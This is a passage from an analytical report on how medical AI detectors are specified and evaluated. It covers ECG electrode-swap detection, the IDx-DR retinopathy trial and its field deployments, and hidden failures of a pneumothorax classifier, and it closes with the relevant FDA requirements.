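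Testing all six swaps of two limb electrodes and all 15 swaps of two chest electrodes would cover 12 of these 15 errors. The other three each involved three or four chest electrodes. In one case, the electrode for V2 was in V3's place, V3 was in V4's and V4 was in V2's. Six chest electrodes allow 20 shifts of this kind, in which three or more neighbours move along by one place and the last one goes to the other end. A developer could test all 41 arrangements made up of these shifts and the 21 swaps, which include every error found in Chennai.

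However, fifteen errors from one hospital are too few to settle the list. None involved swapping a limb electrode with a chest electrode. Ramadurai and colleagues write that such swaps do not normally happen because the limb electrodes are clamps and the chest electrodes are rubber bulbs or pads, in different colours. Krasteva and colleagues consider them quite possible, because a common colour code uses red for both the right arm and C1, and yellow for both the left arm and C2. Both groups could be right about their own equipment, so the specification should name the cable and the type of electrode.

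Test coverage should reflect the severity of an error as well as its frequency. Swapping the right arm and right leg electrodes makes lead II almost flat, because the recorder then compares one leg with the other, and a nurse is likely to notice this. The swap of the left arm and left leg needs more test cases because it was the most common error in Chennai and leaves a recording that looks plausible. The ECG machines there recognised none of the 15 errors.

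### Swaps made by calculation

Pandey and colleagues made 180,000 synthetic recordings from an existing database. Their method converts the leads back into electrode voltages, rearranges the voltages and recalculates the leads. In the example above, the stored values are 0.6 for lead I and 1.2 for lead II. Setting the left leg to zero gives −1.2 for the right arm and −0.6 for the left arm. Exchanging the two arm voltages changes lead I to −0.6 and lead II to 0.6, as in the table.

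The calculation is less certain when a swap involves the right leg, because the recorder did not store that leg's voltage. Krasteva and colleagues assume that it equals the left leg's. To test their formulas for swaps between limb and chest electrodes, they recorded 25 volunteers with the electrodes attached correctly and then with five deliberate swaps of same-coloured electrodes. The volunteers had no history of heart disease, and the same manufacturer's software processed all the recordings.

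A simulated swap, even one made with an exact formula, changes only the order of the electrodes and keeps the clean signal of the original recording. In practice, a nurse in a hurry may also attach one of the swapped electrodes badly. Krasteva and colleagues found only a few studies that tested detectors on real misplacements, and those studies used small, non-public collections of recordings.

Simulation also makes it easy to test a network on patients who are already in its training data, a problem similar to ADIMA's shared-device split. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography* criticises an older study of limb reversals with a nearly perfect score, because the same ECGs were probably used both to generate the reversals and to test the network. Pandey and colleagues tested their network on a held-out part of the original database and on a separate database, PTB-XL. They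 do not state in their abstract whether they split the original database by patient, so the PTB-XL test is more convincing. Huang and colleagues also tested on separate databases.

*Signals Are All You Need*, by Macdonald, Peeters and colleagues, did split its data by patient. Its network receives the 12 leads in any order and identifies each one, which makes it the closest of these systems to ADIMA. It identified 98.5% of the leads correctly, and all 12 correctly in 91.7% of recordings. Versions that could not compare the leads identified only 75.8% correctly.

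Macdonald and colleagues want to locate electrodes for a method of imaging the heart. Their network would need more training before it could detect swapped electrodes, because swapping the arm electrodes inverts lead I, and an inverted lead I is not one of the 12 curves the network was trained to identify.

### False alarms

At a given setting, a detector's sensitivity is the share of recordings with misplaced electrodes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct recordings that it does not flag. The abstracts by Pandey and colleagues and by Zhang and Gregg give neither figure. Both give the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen recording with swapped electrodes higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Pandey and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99, and Zhang and Gregg report at least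 0.99 for every type of swap.

The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how rare swaps are, so it can't be determined from an AUROC of 0.99 alone. Pandey and colleagues report an accuracy of 97% for telling swapped from correct recordings. Suppose their network has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%, and 11 in 1,000 recordings have a limb swap, as in Chennai. For every 1,000 recordings, it would find nearly all 11 swaps but also flag about 30 correct recordings, so roughly three in four alarms would be false.

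This may be acceptable in a clinic, where a nurse can check the electrodes and repeat the recording while the patient is still there. But Pandey and colleagues also propose using the network's output to correct old recordings. Doing this automatically for these 1,000 recordings would repair at most 11 and damage about 30 good ones. Correcting old recordings therefore requires a much higher specificity than prompting a nurse to check the electrodes.

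They also ran the network on the original PTB-XL recordings. It flagged 4.34% as potentially having swapped electrodes, which they call consistent with earlier estimates. But a network with a specificity of 97% would flag 3% of recordings even if none had swapped electrodes. If its sensitivity is also 97%, about 1.4% of the recordings would actually have swaps. The abstract reports no check of the flagged recordings, so the 4.34% is weak evidence that the network finds real mistakes.

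Zhang and Gregg, who work for the device maker Philips, address false alarms more directly. They aim for a specificity of at least 99.9% and compare each ECG with another from the same patient, using 146,000 ECGs from 25,700 patients. Depending on the type of interchange, 42 to 78% of the alarms for limb interchanges and 25 to 63% of those for chest interchanges were correct.

These percentages depend on the assumed frequency of each mistake. Zhang and Gregg write that interchanges typically affect less than 0.1% of recordings, but use 0.43% for swapped arms. If 78% of alarms are right at a frequency of 0.43%, only 45% are right at 0.1% with the same network. A hospital would therefore need to know how often its own staff make each mistake before using the published figures.

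Comparing a patient's recordings can also work without a neural network. Fayn and Rubel (2020), in *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care by Personalized Automatic Detection*, simulate six electrode swaps and compare each result with a reference ECG from the same patient. Any such comparison is limited because some patients have no earlier ECG, and because a heart attack since the last one also changes the recording.

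### Electrodes a few centimetres too high

The count of arrangements assumes that every electrode is in one of the ten correct places, but people often attach the V1 and V2 electrodes, which belong on either side of the breastbone, too high. Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, cite estimates that about half of these electrodes are too high and too far out. This error can hide a heart attack or make the recording look like there was one.

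Ramadurai and colleagues found no electrodes placed too high in their 1,000 ECGs. Their method probably explains the difference, because they repeated only the recordings that looked suspicious, and a slightly displaced electrode can produce a plausible curve. The databases used to simulate electrode swaps presumably also contain many recordings with displaced electrodes that are labelled as correct.

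Rjoob and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings made with 117 electrodes all over the body. From each recording they could take the voltages at the correct height and, for the same heartbeat, one or two rib spaces higher. A third of the 453 people had normal ECGs, a third had previously had heart attacks, and a third had thickened heart muscle.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Network, two rib spaces too high | 93.0% |
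| Network, one rib space too high | 74.7% |
| Eleven physicians, two rib spaces too high | 60% |

Half the recordings were made with correctly placed electrodes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The physicians had a sensitivity of 54.5% and a specificity of 65.4%, even though they knew what to look for. The network clearly did better, but the article does not describe how Rjoob and colleagues separated the patients used for training from those used for testing. The network is also much worse at detecting the smaller displacement.

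A developer also has to specify how far an electrode may be from its proper place before the software flags it. *Does a personalized, uncertainty-aware deep learning framework accurately detect and estimate ECG lead misplacement?*, by Rafiei and colleagues, estimates this distance instead of only flagging an error. On ECGs from the Mayo Clinic, the estimate was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, or 2.0 when the network also used the patient's own ECG pattern. That is too imprecise to enforce a tolerance of one centimetre, which matters because neighbouring rib spaces are only a few centimetres apart.

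### Patients and recorders

An operational design domain for an electrode detector would have to describe the patients as well as the equipment. These factors are easy to leave out:

- **Heart rhythm.** Some older methods detect swaps from the P wave, a small wave that the upper chambers of the heart produce. It is absent in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. A pacemaker changes the shape of the heartbeat too.
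- **Position of the heart.** In a person whose heart lies on the right side, the limb leads look as if someone had swapped the arms. Ramadurai and colleagues excluded such patients, as well as children.
- **Body shape.** It affects where the heart lies relative to the electrodes, and how easily a nurse can feel the ribs.
- **Electrode scheme.** Some recordings use the Mason-Likar scheme, with the limb electrodes on the trunk. Han, Gregg and Babaeizadeh, in *Automatic Detection of ECG Lead-wire Interchange for Conventional and Mason-Likar Lead Systems*, developed a detector and compared its performance on both schemes.
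- **Filters and recorder model.** Krasteva and colleagues filtered their recordings to keep only 0.5 to 25 hertz. Another recorder may keep faster signals, which make sharp peaks taller.

Some studies examine how heart disease affects their networks. Macdonald and colleagues, for example, report more than 97% accuracy for patients with heart attacks and for those with conduction disturbances. But good results for each condition separately do not show how a network performs when conditions combine, such as an irregular rhythm recorded with electrodes on the trunk, and a wrong diagnosis matters most for patients with abnormal hearts.

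### Preventing the mistake with connectors

A hospital can also use keyed connectors, which are plugs that each fit only one socket on the recorder. They need no training data, and they make it physically impossible to attach a wire to the wrong socket, which Krasteva and colleagues say is one way that limb and chest electrodes get swapped.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a mandatory standard for electrode lead wires in *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997) to prevent unintended electrical connections. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires and Patient Cables* requires connectors with a conductive connection to a patient to comply with a clause of an international electrical safety standard, but a compliant wire can still be attached to the wrong arm.

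Keyed connectors cannot prevent this either, because they control only the end of the wire that goes into the recorder. An aircraft part has its own plug, so a keyed connector can keep a motor off a lighting port, but a patient's skin has no matching socket for each electrode. Differently shaped electrodes help a little. If limb clamps cannot go on the chest and chest electrodes cannot go on the limbs, only 24 × 720 = 17,280 of the 3,628,800 arrangements remain. This rules out 99.5% of the arrangements but would not have prevented any of the 15 errors in Chennai.

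Mounting the six chest electrodes in a fixed order on one strip would have prevented the four chest errors there, though someone could still attach the strip too high. Rjoob and colleagues mention a sliding ruler for finding the right position, and suspect that cost has kept hospitals from widely adopting such devices. Krasteva and colleagues cite a case in which training and technical improvements together reduced cable reversals from 4.8% to 1.2%.

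## Retinopathy and pneumothorax detectors: what an intended-use statement leaves out

Makers of medical devices write an intended-use statement, but usually not an ODD. The statement covers what the device is for, who uses it, whom they use it on and with what equipment. In the United States, the indications for use specify the disease and the patients, and the labelling adds instructions and warnings.

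For an electrode detector, an intended-use statement might read "to detect swapped limb electrodes in adults". This specifies the task and the patients' age group, but not whether the detector has to work on people with pacemakers or how many of them the test should include. An operational design domain (ODD) would list heart rhythm as a parameter, with its possible values and their expected proportions.

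Such gaps have had measurable effects in detectors that check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and in detectors that check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung.

### The domain of IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the agency authorised in any field of medicine. Staff at a family doctor's office take two photographs of each eye, and the software either reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy or prompts them to take better photographs. The system is autonomous in that no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

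The indication is two sentences long. In the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, it covers adults with diabetes whom nobody has previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and one camera, the Topcon NW400. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the summary in full, contains many more conditions. Arranged like an ODD, they look like this:

| Condition | Limit in the FDA's summary |
| --- | --- |
| Patient | adult with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
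| Camera | Topcon NW400 |
| Photographs | one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
| Operator | health care provider with standard training |
| Focus and image quality | "good quality, in-focus", no numbers |
| Clouding of the lens | no limit, but a warning that cataract may prevent a result |
| Pupil size | no limit |
| Room lighting | no limit |
| Internet connection | necessary, no minimum speed |

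Naming the camera fixes many parameters at once, including the lens, the sensor and the flash. Innolitics also gives two numerical limits from a later clearance of IDx-DR, in 2021: a 45° field of view and at least 22 pixels per degree. These limits describe the camera's output well, but a blurred photograph can meet both.

The indication is also broader than the population in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters or previous laser treatment of the retina. Since the indication does not mention eyesight, the permissive assumption would include a diabetic patient with blurred vision. The FDA's summary describes the labelling as being for patients without visual symptoms, but someone who reads only the indication will not find that restriction.

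A separate quality algorithm in the software checks whether the photographs show the right area and whether their focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. Like ADIMA's autoencoder, it stops unsuitable inputs before they reach the diagnostic part. The domain is hard to review from outside because its boundary is whatever the algorithm accepts.

### The trial in ten doctors' offices

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them without knowing the software's answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

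| Step | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| No complete grading from the reading centre | 40 |
| No usable result from IDx-DR | 33 |
| Included in the accuracy figures | 819 |

Of these 819 people, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, after statistical adjustment, are 87.2% and 90.7%.

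The trial paper states that the sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%. The estimate did, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. Success formally required ruling out a sensitivity of 75%, and the trial was large enough to have a good chance of doing so if the true sensitivity was 85%.

The accuracy figures leave out the 33 people without a result, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83.2%. If they count as detected, because the label's instructions are to retest or refer them, sensitivity is 88.0%. Which figure is right depends on whether those patients attend the retest or referral appointment.

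IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 cases judged sight-threatening from the photographs, including all 16 of the most advanced form. This gives more reason for confidence, because the misses were mostly milder cases, where a repeat test may still catch the disease in time. But with only 16 advanced cases tested, the true rate of missed advanced cases could still be as high as 17%, by the same formula as for ADIMA's LEDs.

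An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the stricter comparison. The professional images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the photographs IDx-DR received, so some patients may have had damage outside the frame that no improvement to the network could have detected.

A smaller study tested whether the detector's answer depends on the operator or the individual camera. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the named model. Five of the 240 sets of photographs were unusable, and all but one of the other 235 gave the same answer as the other sets from that person. This is good evidence that the results are repeatable, but it comes from only 24 people. The FDA requires developers of such devices to justify any assumption that several samples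 from one patient are independent. The same rule would have been useful for ADIMA's 20 curves per LED.

### Pupils, lenses and who drops out

The trial data show that at least two conditions for which the table sets no limits affect whether IDx-DR gives a result. One is pupil size. The operators first made up to three attempts without eye drops. If all three failed, they widened the pupils with drops and made up to three more.

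| Retries needed | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| None | 64.7% |
| One | 8.5% |
| Two | 3.2% |
| Three | 19.7% |
| Four | 3.4% |
| Five | 0.5% |

The third retry was the first attempt with dilating drops. The jump at that point means that, for about a fifth of the participants, photographs failed three times with the natural pupil and succeeded on the first attempt after dilation. An ODD could therefore require a minimum pupil diameter, such as 4 millimetres. That number is invented for illustration, and a developer would have to determine the actual minimum by measurement.

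The other condition is a clouded lens. Among the 120 people whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, 35 (29%) were left out of the analysis, compared with 38 of the other 772 (5%). Some of this difference may come from people who lacked good images of any kind.

Race may matter as well. Black participants made up 28.2% of those in the analysis but 46.6% of those left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but they divided participants into nine categories, most with only a few people, which makes a difference in one category harder to detect. A direct comparison of black participants with all others gives a p-value of about 0.001. The published table does not separate the people IDx-DR rejected from those the reading centre could not grade, so it does not show whether the software caused the difference. Among the people who got a result, the trial found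 no significant effect of race on accuracy.

As with swapped electrodes, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the problem is. In the trial, 72.7% were correct. To find enough cases, the team had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar, which improved coverage of the disease but made the sample less representative. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about half of the positive results wrong. The indication doesn't give this proportion, so a clinic has to work it out from its own patients.

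### Google's system in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used a different retinopathy detector, developed by Google. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could deliver.

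*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review) reports that Google's system identified signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy but rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that lighting differed between clinics and affected the images.

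Room lighting probably matters partly because pupils narrow in a bright room, so less light from the retina reaches the camera. A developer who tests only in a darkened room will not notice this and will leave lighting out of the domain, even though the system depends on it.

The rejections did not lower the accuracy figure, because accuracy covers only the images the software accepts. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the software detects it in 90% of those whose images it accepts. If it rejects the images of 4% of them, it detects the disease in about 86 of the 100. If it rejects 21%, it detects about 71, and its accuracy on the accepted images is still 90%. The patients whose images it rejects depend on someone arranging another examination.

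In Thailand, a rejected image meant a visit to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for patients who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Editing is risky because a brightened image may pass the quality check without containing any more detail.

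The system also sent images over the internet for analysis. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours because the connection was slow. IDx-DR also depends on an internet connection, and its public summary gives no minimum speed.

Beede and colleagues responded during the study by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patients' records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. This helped patients without changing the network or its threshold, but it required specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

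Camera models also differ within Thailand. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models in the Thai national screening programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. An indication that names a single camera would exclude most of that programme, but leaving the camera unnamed would require evidence for every model in use.

### Other clinics and newer trials

Later figures suggest that the Thai clinics were not unusual. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that 8 to 39% of images were rejected in a Thai study at several sites. In the United States, The Hospitalist reported that 42.5% of primary care photographs in one study were unusable. Screening was more successful in eye clinics, where trained photographers took the pictures, according to Madelyn Class of Temple University, who led the study. Medical assistants took them in primary care.

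The operators in the IDx-DR trial were beginners, so training alone cannot explain why it did so much better. But they followed a strict procedure that allowed up to six attempts and up to 30 minutes for the eye drops to work, whereas a busy clinic may give up after the first attempt. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because the trial's 4% counts patients who never got a result, while the other two figures count individual images.

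A developer that changes the camera needs new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and covering a smaller area of the retina. The developer tested the new system at eight primary care sites in 2023. According to the FDA's record, the indication for EyeArt, a competing system, includes two Canon models and the Topcon NW400.

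Companies continue to run trials of this kind. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the AEYE-DS system with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer. Controlled studies like these can measure accuracy, but they show less about how well a system works in a clinic that takes its photographs in a hurry. An evaluation of EyeArt that Retinal Physician cites is closer to ordinary use because it included 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres.

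*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a claim by IDx-DR's manufacturer that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. That figure doesn't measure how many patients left without a result. The software already records each exam, so the manufacturer could publish each clinic's rejection rate, which would show where conditions differ from those in the trial.

### The chest drain

With the retinopathy systems, the nurse can at least see that an image was rejected. A condition missing from the intended-use statement can also produce confident wrong answers, which may go unnoticed if average performance is good.

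A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many missed cases had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

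| Pneumothorax cases | Area under the curve (AUROC) |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, and the network had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. In effect, it was partly an unintended detector of connected devices. It did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because they were not yet being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

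Suppose the network detects 95% of pneumothorax cases with a chest drain and 50% of those without. In a test set of 100 cases, 80 of them with a drain, it would detect 76 + 10 = 86, so the developer would report a sensitivity of 86%. But in a hospital's emergency department, where hardly any patient has a drain yet, the software would miss about half the cases.

The AUROC behaves in the same way. If w is the share of cases with a drain, and both groups are compared with the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, then

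overall AUROC = w × (AUROC with drain) + (1 − w) × (AUROC without drain).

With the published values this gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, slightly above the reported 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and they may have used different comparison images for the two groups. The large gap between the groups does not depend on this discrepancy.

They also report that the network's positive results were right 90% of the time for images with a drain and 60% of the time for images without one. This comparison is less informative because pneumothorax is presumably more common among people with a drain, which raises their percentage even if the network is equally good in both groups.

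The labels in this collection are another weakness. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they came from written radiology reports, not from a check of each image, and that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. The paper therefore repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax. It studies newer models that process both text and images, and it again finds failures on particular diagnoses despite a good average.

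An intended use such as "to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays of adults" would be accurate for the network that relies on chest drains. It names the disease, the kind of image and the patients, but it doesn't expose the failure. To expose it, the developer would have to think of the drain, and could then easily add "with or without a chest drain" and report the two groups separately, or restrict the test to untreated patients.

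### Searching for groups nobody listed

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. In the first, an expert lists the groups in advance and labels the test data accordingly. They tried this on a hip fracture detector whose sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Only 38 of the 643 cases were subtle fractures, but by these percentages they account for about four of the network's 12 misses.

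Like an ODD, such a list protects only against the failures its author thought of, and it can go out of date, for example when a new treatment leaves a new kind of mark on the image.

The second way is to look through the network's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the drains. This doesn't require predicting the pattern in advance, but someone has to recognise it. Radiologists can easily see a drain but may have trouble seeing a slight difference in how a scanner processes its images.

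The third way is to let software group similar cases and then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the outputs of the network's last layer before the final scores. In the group with few errors, 84% of cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have noticed this difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the cases usefully. Metal implants, on which the network made few errors, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

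Developers more often divide their test data by attributes already in the patient's file, such as age and sex. This can reveal a performance gap but suggest the wrong cause. Earlier studies found that pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference in the original data, but not after balancing the data by the presence of drains, and attributes a large part of the gap to reliance on drains. A developer who saw only the gap might collect more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex, and the network would still rely on drains.

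*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a harder case, in which performance drops because of image properties that no clinical record contains. Monitors that measure an image's distance from the training data tend to catch extreme images but miss these subtle changes. Training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, so grouping images by the network's outputs may not reveal the difference that the developer is looking for either.

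None of these methods proves that the list of groups is complete. The second and third can reveal a condition missing from the list, but only if there are enough cases. If only three people in a test set have an untreated pneumothorax, neither a radiologist nor a program is likely to find a pattern in the errors.

### What the FDA requires

When it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA also set requirements for later devices of the same type. The developer must:

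- describe how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, and set minimum specifications for them
- test performance "under anticipated conditions of use"
- measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera
- provide training in taking good photographs, and test whether it works
- describe in the labelling the patients and the clinical environment of the trial.

These come close to an ODD in places. The MIT Technology Review article said in 2020 that the existing rules focused primarily on accuracy. That is too sweeping for this type of device, because the list already included training and usability. But "anticipated conditions" has the same weakness as "all known" variations in the runway study. A developer who did not anticipate a bright examination room can satisfy the requirement with a trial in ten dark ones.

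The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes it as 67 pages on managing such products throughout their life, including the user interface, risks and data. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's B-list, which ranks below its A-list. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still treated the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

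The FDA has gone further with changes after approval, which a manufacturer can describe in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance to December 2024, while National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025, so the agency appears to have issued two final versions.

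Such a plan could suit a system like ADIMA, where a new batch of LEDs may require retraining. The developer would describe in advance which data to collect from the new batch and which tests the retrained network must pass. The plan would help only with changes that somebody foresaw and noticed, so nobody would start the procedure if an airline switched suppliers without telling the developer.

### What outsiders can learn from a public summary

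The FDA's summary of IDx-DR is unusually informative. It gives the participants' age, sex, race and type of diabetes, the number who needed eye drops, and confidence intervals for the main results. It also gives a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, which assumes that IDx-DR was wrong about everyone without a complete grading from the reading centre.

It gives the number of people without a result as 33 in one passage and 38 in another, while Abràmoff and colleagues give 33 throughout. The difference matters little, since the share of people who got a result is 96.1% with the first number and 95.6% with the second.

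A clinic deciding whether to buy the system would have more use for the rejection rate at each of the ten sites, a description of their rooms, and the quality algorithm's thresholds. The summary omits all three, though it reports that results did not vary significantly by site. The full labelling may contain more about these conditions, since the summary refers readers to it for a complete list of warnings. Some information about the operating domain is only in the trial paper, where readers have to calculate from a table how often people with cloudy lenses dropped out.

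For the version the FDA cleared in 2021, Innolitics describes a usability study with untrained operators and refers readers to the 2018 record for the main clinical data. That may be justified if the diagnostic part of the software had not changed, but it means a clinic buying the newer version is relying on photographs taken at ten American doctors' offices in the first half of 2017.
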